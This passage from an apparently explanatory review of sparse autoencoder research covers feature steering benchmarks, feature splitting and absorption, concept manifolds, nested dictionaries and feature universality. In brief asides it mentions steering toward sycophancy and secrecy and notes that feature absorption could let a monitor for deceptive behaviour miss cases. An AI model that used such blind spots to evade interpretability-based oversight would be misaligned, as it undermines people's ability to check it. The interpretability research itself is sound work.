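The toll and car examples are what one would expect from earlier steering, since the chosen topic appears where it doesn't belong. But neither the benefits listed in 2023 nor Casper's predictions mentioned that steering a landmark feature might change what a model says it is. A chat model normally explains that it is an AI when asked about its appearance, and the steering overrode that answer.

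Later experiments suggest that steering can push a feature's topic into replies about unrelated subjects, which is a simpler explanation than the feature having altered a self-image inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steered Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with SAE features and published a random selection of the replies. When they turned up a feature for ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model wrote that Disney "started life as a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". When they turned up a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing.

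In these replies, the steered concept replaces the subject of the question. The same substitution would make Claude describe itself as a bridge when asked about its appearance. Asking Golden Gate Claude to describe somebody else would have helped to separate the two explanations. If it also described other people as bridges, its self-description would need no special explanation. Without that test, the self-description is an unanticipated finding but weak evidence about how the model represents itself. The assistant feature is a better lead because it responds to text about assistants, and steering it to only negative two times its maximum changed the model's persona.

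Another reply went beyond the expected topic in a way that substitution does not explain. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested some kind of internal conflict. They had expected only the abuse, based on the feature's description. A plausible explanation for the self-criticism is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet to resist such language, so the layers after the intervention reacted to what the model had just written.

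### From activating text to effects

Templeton and colleagues treated steering as a test of their interpretations. They had interpreted each feature using only text in which it was active, and then intervened on it in conversations in which it was inactive. The effects still matched their interpretations, which they considered compelling evidence that the interpretations line up with how the model uses the features.

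This argument is good but limited. As with the Arabic feature, the SAE's training made no use of these effects, so the match is use-novel. A description based only on incidental properties of the activating text would often have failed the test. But the researchers picked the features they showed, and the model does not reach an activation of ten times the maximum on its own. The effect shows how later layers respond to an extreme input, not what a feature does at its normal strength alongside the hundreds of others active on the same token.

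Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested steering more systematically. The researchers clamped 29 features related to social bias and politics to values from −20 to 20 and measured the effects with multiple-choice tests of knowledge, social bias and political opinion. Values between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. If the units were the same as in May, Golden Gate Claude's setting of 10 was well outside it.

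Within the safe range, many effects were as expected. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47. Other effects did not follow from the descriptions:

| Feature, raised from −5 to 5 | Expected effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias score changed: it rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
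| Anti-abortion views | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50 points | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6 points |
| Concern about immigration | Anti-immigration answers rose by only 3.9 points | |

Even the effect on gender bias was ambiguous, because "awareness of gender bias" names a topic, and one could as easily have expected the score to fall. The researchers suggested that the model had overemphasized gender in its answers, which the test then counted as bias, and that the concepts behind the anti-abortion and immigration answers might be correlated. They fitted both explanations to results they already had. Turning up the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature did more or less what a designer would want, lowering bias scores in all nine categories of one test with little loss of accuracy.

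The researchers had identified features by the contexts that activate them, and they concluded that there is "no inherent reason" for those contexts to correspond directly to the features' effects. This is a considerable retreat from the argument made in May. However, they added that prompts written to influence the same political answers had side effects comparable to steering, so the problem may lie partly in how opinions are connected in the model.

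In May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic measured how well the text that activates a feature predicts its effect in difficult cases. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that are easier to trace from layer to layer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they turned it down. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

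| Information given to Claude | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and most favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than chance with activating text alone. The groups consisted of lookalikes, so the score doesn't measure how often an ordinary description misleads, but one pair shows how it can. Two features both responded to "green" and favoured tokens for green, but only one affected the answer to "What is the color of grass?" The other connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, so the researchers predicted that it would matter when a question asked for such a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and turned the feature down, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue. This is a small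 result, but the prediction was made before the test and could easily have failed.

### Would any direction do?

If the linear representation hypothesis is right, any method that finds a concept's direction should be able to steer the model with it. So even if every feature's steering effect perfectly matched its description, that would not show that the dictionary was needed.

Templeton and colleagues ran their own small comparison on seven cases in which one or two examples had been enough to find a feature that steered the model successfully. From the same examples, they built a steering vector without the dictionary by subtracting the average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, and they tuned its strength by hand. This simpler vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy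 and code errors, only the feature worked.

This result is weak evidence that dictionaries work better, because the comparison started from cases where the features had already succeeded, and one or two examples give a very noisy average. The researchers acknowledged this. They expected that the simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples, and left a rigorous comparison to others.

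Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, supplied one. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, so each one had a feature that supposedly matched it. Methods that needed examples got 144 for each concept, half of them negative. A judge model then rated every steered reply from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept (*c*), whether it followed the user's instruction (*i*), and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

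$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give examples of zero and nonzero scores. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. The guide to Beijing got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. Much of what made Golden Gate Claude entertaining would lower its score under this system.

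| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones | 0.239 |
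| SAE | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.165 |
| LAT | Extracts a direction from differences between pairs of activations, as Zou and colleagues did | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to recognize the concept | 0.098 |

DiffMean is essentially the vector that had failed in five of the seven cases with Sonnet, but with 72 examples on each side, it beat the SAE. SAE features still did better than two other methods that used labelled examples, so their performance was ordinary for this group. ReFT-r1's score is the most informative for the theory, because ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as the SAE. A single direction can evidently steer well, but the dictionary usually didn't contain the best one.

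Wu and colleagues blamed the SAE's low score partly on its feature labels, which another model had written from text that activated the features. These labels often described single tokens instead of broader concepts. So the researchers also tried using the training examples to select the feature that best recognized each concept, but this lowered the score slightly, to 0.157. Here too, a feature that responded reliably to a concept did not necessarily make the model produce it.

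### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, made that gap the basis of a reply. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favours. Then they pushed the feature to a high value after the neutral words "In my experience," and looked at the token from the list that the model now ranked highest. Its output score is the rise in

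$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where *r* is the token's rank, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the token's probability. For tokens near the top of the ranking, this is practically the probability itself. A feature for "hair" scored 0.81, and turning it up produced passable sentences about a girl with messy hair. A feature that responds to the word "primary" scored close to zero. At high values it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word.

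The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. If this holds generally, the features in the May 2024 demonstrations were not typical, because their effects matched the text that activated them. However, the scores count individual tokens, so they could miss such a match in abstract features. Features in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues worked, scored low on both.

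Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model and discarded features with low output scores. The comparison scores in the table are Wu and colleagues' published results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without discarding features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
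| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Feature selection accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 occurred before they discarded any features. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain that earlier rise. If repeating the test can nearly triple a score, comparing the new SAE scores with the old scores of other methods is risky. They also report that the SAE reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure compares it with LoRA. It reached 87% of the performance of ReFT-r1, the best of the methods that steer through activations.

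The average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter. In a separate sample, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't exclude it when the dictionary lacks a good feature for it.

If researchers choose features by their steering effects, good steering on other prompts shows that those effects are stable, but it doesn't test the May 2024 argument that the text activating a feature predicts its effect. The same limit applies to the results of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selected features by how they change the model's confidence in its tokens, which raised the average AxBench score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

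The study by Jørgensen and Hansen comes closer to testing the original argument. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by how often each feature was active in posts with a given tag. In the larger Gemma model, the selected features steered almost as well as LoRA on several of the sites, though still worse than prompting. Removing the output score, which they had used as a filter, made little difference. So features chosen only for what activates them often had the matching effect, which surprised the researchers.

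This partly restores the case that Templeton and colleagues made, with two reservations. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, so they tested the concepts that the dictionary's features matched best. They also could not get the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for checking what a feature means but less useful in a product.

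None of these experiments isolates what sparsity contributes. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) comes closest. It compares a method that searches for the best change to a model's sparse features with one that optimizes the dense activations directly. Both methods were used to make answers fit six levels of learning goals, from remembering to creating. The sparse method scored higher on five of the six, but by modest margins on the AxBench scale, for example 0.950 to 0.907 for understanding, 0.764 to 0.697 for creating, and 1.399 to 1.389 for evaluating. On this evidence, most of the steering effect comes from finding a suitable direction, and the dictionary adds a little.

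Templeton and colleagues expected features to be most valuable for revealing directions that nobody had thought to look for. Steering benchmarks hardly measure this, because they start with a list of concepts that already have names.

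## What feature splitting turned out to mean, 2024 to 2026

A dictionary can reveal unexpected directions only if its features match something the model uses, and feature splitting makes it hard to tell which ones do. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Sonnet might have eleven San Francisco features, or it might have a few general ones that the dictionary combines in eleven ways. It might also represent the city continuously, with no natural number of parts.

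### Finer units or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that larger dictionaries come closer to a fixed set of very specific "true features". They also noted that the model might represent the word "the" and the subject of the text separately, and that the sparsity penalty might be what produced their many features for "the". In February 2024, Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argued that the sparsity penalty explains feature splitting in general in this way.

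Till imagined a model with three "true features", two common and often active together, and the third rare. An SAE with three dictionary entries should learn one for each feature. But it could instead learn one for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the two together, and leave out the rare feature. It would then represent the common pair with one active entry instead of two. Till argued that this lowers the loss if the third feature is rare enough and the sparsity penalty strong enough. A larger dictionary has room for the rare feature, but it may use that room for more combinations, such as the same pair in different proportions.

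Splitting follows if a dictionary learns combinations of the model's features as single units. Suppose a model has separate directions for "the", mathematical prose, topology and algebra. A small dictionary might combine the first two because they often occur together. A larger one has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology, even though the model has no single direction for that combination.

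Both readings explain why split features have similar directions. Either the model packs related features closely together, or the combinations share a component. The clusters that researchers saw in 2023 therefore can't decide between the readings, but other observations can:

| | Finer "true features" | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the dictionary | Splitting ends when every true feature has an entry | Splitting continues while common combinations remain |
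| General features | Rough summaries of finer ones | Real units, inactive in the dictionary whenever a combination replaces them |
| Direction of a narrow feature | A unit of its own | Roughly a sum of more general directions |
| Change of training method | The narrow features should remain | General features should reappear |

Till proposed testing the last row by penalizing the SAE for learning similar directions. If the model's own features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely harm reconstruction, and general features should appear. A reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. The small drop agrees with Till's expectation, but a reconstruction score can't show whether general features appeared.

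### What the sparsity penalty rewards

The incentive is clearest when one concept implies another. Let **g** be the model's direction for "starts with S" and **s** its direction for the word "short". Both are perpendicular and have length 1. On the word "short", both are active at strength 1, so the activation vector is **g** + **s**.

As with "the" and physics, replacing two separate features with a merged one, whose direction is (**g** + **s**)/√2, lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. But here the combination doesn't take up an extra entry. The word "short" always starts with S, so the dictionary never needs a feature for **s** alone and can use that entry for the merged feature. The general feature then has to stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include **g** twice. Encoder weights of **g** − **s** for the general feature and √2 **s** for the merged one achieve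 this:

| Input | General feature | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Another word that starts with S (**g**) | 1 | 0 |
| "short" (**g** + **s**) | 0 | 1.41 |

The general feature now looks like a detector for S but does not fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption and proved that the penalty favours it. In their proof, δ is the share of **g** that the specific feature has taken over. The specific feature's direction is **s** + δ**g**, and on "short" the general feature's activation falls to 1 − δ. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect while the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.

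That sum ignores the length of the merged direction, which grows with δ. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues' loss does, the total is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 to 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. The reduction is smaller, but absorbing more always lowers the penalty.

When neither concept implies the other, a combination needs its own entry, and Till's trade-off applies. Each time the common pair occurs, a combined feature reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Each time the rare concept occurs alone, leaving it out adds an error of 1 but avoids a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, the combination is worth an entry if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare concept. This condition is easy to meet in ordinary text, where "the" in a passage about physics is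 surely far more than 15 times as common as the name of a little-known London borough.

Chanin and colleagues tested the two cases with artificial data. They used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%, and trained an SAE with four entries. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, even though some occasionally occurred together. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE absorbed it as the proof describes. The penalty weight was only 0.00003, but even a tiny penalty is enough because absorption doesn't use up an entry or add any error.

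### Absorption in a spelling task

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general concept whose correct cases they could list, so they chose the first letters of words. They showed Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked it for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe to find the model's direction for each letter, then looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

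One dictionary had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all such words and no others. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word, and a feature specific to "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it was about five times as active as the S feature usually is, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

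Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, switching the feature off had no significant effect. This is strong evidence for the combination reading, at least for this word. The model gets the first letter of "short" from a general S direction, and the dictionary had put part of that direction into a narrow feature.

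Other splits in the same task were harmless. One dictionary had one feature for lower-case L and another for upper-case L. Both are easy to recognize, and together they cover the letter.

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed only if the probe recognized the letter, all the features for that letter were inactive, and a single other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect than the rest. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data and thought the count was probably too low, since it misses cases where absorption is spread over several features or a feature for the letter is still weakly active. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

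Till had anticipated absorption seven months earlier, writing that the features for single concepts would need inhibitory weights to keep them inactive when a combination was active. The S feature is inactive on "short" in the same way. But Till did not estimate how often this would happen, and the argument concerned concepts that often occur together, not concepts that imply one another.

A feature's strongest examples can't show which cases it misses, so someone who relied on it to detect biased or deceptive behaviour might never notice the cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

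Weakening the sparsity constraint is only a partial remedy. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE mixes correlated concepts if too few or too many features are active per token, and most SAEs in use have too few. The combination reading is therefore right that excessive sparsity distorts features, but it doesn't account for every distortion.

### Dictionaries trained on dictionaries

Till had also suggested checking whether the direction of a narrow feature is roughly a sum of the directions of more general ones. If this held consistently for different groups of features, Till wrote, it would be reasonable to regard splitting as an artefact of SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first.

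Their first dictionary had 49,152 features for the small model GPT-2. The meta-SAE had to rebuild those 49,152 directions from only 2,304 broader ones, using about four for each. Many of the results made sense:

| Feature in the first dictionary | Some of its components in the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E |
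| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To test whether the components were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time in a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so the test was not very hard. The meta-SAE also captured only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, so part of each direction may be specific to its feature.

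Either reading can explain a single shared component, since related features have similar directions. Several unrelated components are harder to explain if narrow features are the model's basic units. Being close to the features for other physicists would not give the Einstein feature a component for the letter E. But the meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its 2,304 directions may be combinations too.

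Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, using a method they call stitching. They inserted features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose cosine similarity with every existing feature was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, suggesting that they added new information. More similar features usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

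When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features fell below that threshold. One of them responds to "make sure" and has no similar feature in the smaller dictionary. On text where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger one, which shows that the smaller dictionary was missing information as well as representing it less precisely. This limits the 2023 idea that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one, and shows that combinations are only part of what a larger dictionary adds.

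Leask and colleagues argue from these results that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones contain features that break down into others, so no single size meets all the conditions. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small models and from dictionaries far smaller than those for Sonnet. It counts against the claim that a large enough SAE will find the model's units, but the researchers remain unsure whether a model has such units at all.

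An earlier search for the right number of features had also failed. In May 2023, months before anyone had named feature splitting, Anthropic proposed measuring how much information it takes to write down both a dictionary and its activations. A larger dictionary takes more information, but sparser activations take less. On artificial data, the best trade-off between information and error came when the dictionary had exactly as many features as the data. The researchers wrote that finding the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". In October, Bricken and colleagues reported no compelling sign of it. The test was unusually clear for this field because Anthropic had specified in advance which pattern would support a fixed set of features. Not finding the pattern is weaker evidence against such a set, because noise or imperfect training could hide it.

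### Features that cover a curve

The first two readings assume that a concept is a single direction. The third builds on the feature manifolds that Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023. In this reading, a concept occupies a curve or surface, and there is no correct number of features.

The best-known example is the days of the week. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together reconstruct the activations for the day names as a circle. A circle can represent the way the week repeats, with Sunday next to Monday, while a single direction can represent only more or less of something.

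Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle to see what adding features would do. Two features per axis, pointing in opposite directions, are enough to reconstruct every point. But the loss kept falling slightly with what the researchers call tiling, in which the SAEs covered the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc.

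The L1 penalty explains why. Suppose that *n* evenly spaced directions of length 1 cover a circle of radius 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest. The average penalty is then

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

| Features on the circle | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| No limit | 1 |

The penalty keeps falling as features are added, but after 24 features the further reduction is tiny. With four features, a point halfway between two of them has a penalty of 1.41, and giving it its own feature lowers that to 1, the same proportional reduction as for "short". The sparsity penalty therefore drives splitting on both the second and third readings. On the second, the model represents separate concepts that happen to occur together, while on the third it represents one quantity that varies continuously. Till's example, in which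 the same two concepts combine in different proportions, lies between these two readings.

Tiling could also use up entries that the SAE needs for rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues analysed this with a simple model in which the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature that has *n* entries is *n*^−β. The number of different features that an SAE with *N* entries discovers then follows one of two laws:

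$$D(N) \propto N \;\;\text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} \;\;\text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

In the second case, entries accumulate on common curved features because tiling them more finely keeps reducing the loss. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would discover only about 6.3 times as many features. The effect was much stronger in one simulation, where a single very common curved feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

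Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. But when the points in their experiments varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra features soon stopped improving their SAEs, which did not tile. If a real model represents a concept's intensity by distance from the centre, as seems plausible, tiling may be a minor problem.

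The evidence that language models contain such curves is stronger. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fed Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in an age, a temperature, a day or a colour. In each case, the activations formed a smooth shape in which similar values were close together. They then moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This makes it less likely that the shape is only a by-product of the plotting method.

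Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, then examined how SAEs represent curves. They built artificial data from known shapes and varied how many features could be active at once:

| Pattern | How features cover the shape |
|---|---|
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own small patch |
| Compact capture | A small, fixed group of features covers the whole shape together |
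| Dilution | Many features cover overlapping regions of different sizes |

Compact capture worked best with about four active features, and allowing many more led to dilution. Dictionaries for real models also showed dilution. In one example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "cold weather" is active at one end of a temperature curve and a feature labelled "extreme heat" is active at the other. The labels are reasonable, but neither one shows that the model has a temperature scale.

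Bhalla and colleagues say that curves also explain several known weaknesses of SAEs, including dictionaries that differ between training runs and poor results from steering with single features. These explanations are accommodations, since the weaknesses were known first and other theories account for them too. A better test was their search for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude one another. The search used no labels, and it recovered curves they had already found by other means, along with new ones. They warn that the search is unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things.

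The concepts in these experiments are inherently continuous, so the results don't show that a curve lies behind the eleven features for San Francisco or the one feature for "short". Different readings may well be right for different features. The third reading is also the hardest to refute, because it fits both splitting that never ends and splitting that ends early because a model's curves are easy to cover.

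### Nested dictionaries as a test

The explanation of absorption makes a firmer prediction. If a general feature develops holes because a specific feature can cover for it, then training the general feature to work without the specific one should close the holes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE that does this. Like the Russian dolls it is named after, it contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each has to reconstruct the input on its own, and the training loss adds up their errors:

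$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *M* is the list of sizes. A separate rule limits how many features can be active, and another term revives dead ones.

The "short" example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the S feature, the outer one also contains the "short" feature, and each has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1.

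| | S feature active on "short" | S feature inactive on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the inner dictionary | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 2 |
| Loss of the outer dictionary | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.14 |

Absorption still saves 0.06 in the outer dictionary, but it now costs 0.9 in the inner one.

Bussmann and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAE and a nested SAE on artificial features arranged in a tree. The ordinary SAE absorbed general features into specific ones, while the nested SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly. They saw the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. As ordinary dictionaries grew from 300 to 1,000 features, a feature for female words stopped activating on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A nested dictionary with 25,000 features kept both the general feature and the one for "Lily".

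For the main test, they trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, each containing four smaller dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features. They repeated Chanin and colleagues' spelling task and compared the results with those of six other designs. BatchTopK, in the table below, is their design without the smaller dictionaries inside. It keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

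| With 40 active features per token | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, though reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. The drop is good evidence that the training objective causes most absorption. If the model itself instead treated "short" as an exception among words that start with S, we would not expect changing only the SAE to remove the exception. Nobody had predicted how large the drop would be, only that absorption would fall.

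The success is weaker evidence that the general features are the ones the model uses, because the loss would force the first 2,048 features to be broad for any data that can be sorted into categories and subcategories. The spelling task is a partial check, because the probe finds the letter directions without using the dictionary.

Another check used classifiers trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse was a woman. The researchers removed the features that encoded gender and measured how well the classifier could then identify the profession. Nested dictionaries did better than all six alternatives, so their features separated the two concepts more cleanly. Nested dictionaries also improved or held steady on most measures as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

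Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the problems of large dictionaries come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) agrees that nesting substantially reduces absorption and splitting, but points out that nothing guarantees that different training runs or sparsity levels will produce the same useful features. Nesting also can't determine how many features a circle of weekdays should have, since the researcher still chooses the size of every nested dictionary.

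Most absorption measurements also come from one kind of hierarchy, words grouped by first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, still measures absorption and splitting with the same spelling task. First letters are easy to check, but a model might organize cities, emotions or areas of mathematics quite differently.

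## Similar features in different models, 2020 to 2026

The features in a dictionary depend on its size and on how researchers train it. Researchers can also train dictionaries on different models and check whether the same features appear. They expected this to happen before anyone had trained a dictionary on a language model.

### A speculative claim from 2020

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, the third of which was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". This claim, which they called universality, came more than three years before the first SAE results on language models and is the clearest dated forecast behind any of the well-known successes. They labelled it speculative and, as a warning, recalled that the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and that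 the third was badly wrong.

Their evidence came from image models. They had seen two kinds of neurons in several networks of different designs and in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. One kind detects curves, and the other detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such simple features were typical.

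The forecast doesn't specify what share of features should recur, how to measure similarity or which models to compare, so almost any amount of overlap would fit it. Olah and colleagues were more exact about what would count as good evidence. A high correlation between two neurons doesn't prove that they do the same job, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, are active on many of the same pictures. They wanted researchers to first work out what several features do, then show that those same features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in many models. The best evidence would be a feature that someone discovers in an artificial network and biologists later find in a brain.

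Part of the 2020 forecast already had support when it was made. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and paired up their neurons. They posed a question rather than a prediction, and the results were mixed. In the first layer, correlations between paired neurons ranged from close to 1 down to about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also learned some rare ones of its own. Groups of neurons in different networks also covered the same small subspaces using different individual directions. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, leaving one neuron without a partner.

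### Pairing features by when they are active

Researchers can't directly compare feature directions from two models, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. They compare activations instead. Both models read the same text, which gives each feature a list of numbers, one per token. If *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the activation of feature *i* in the first model on token *t*, and *g*ⱼ(*t*) that of feature *j* in the second, their correlation is

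$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t\left[(f_i(t)-\bar f_i)(g_j(t)-\bar g_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The bars stand for averages over all tokens and the σs for standard deviations. The best match for feature *i* is the feature *j* with the highest correlation.

A simple case gives a sense of the scale. Suppose two features are each either on or off, each is on for a share *p* of all tokens, and a share *q* of each feature's activations coincide with the other's. Then

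$$r = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

Most features are rare, so *p* is close to zero and *r* is close to *q*. A correlation of 0.72 would mean that about 72% of the activations coincide. For real features, the correlation also depends on the strength of the activations.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method in 2023 to two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, each with its own dictionary of 4,096 features. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its best match. Choosing the best match inflates both medians, because some candidates will correlate by chance. It may inflate the median for features more, because there were eight times as many features as neurons.

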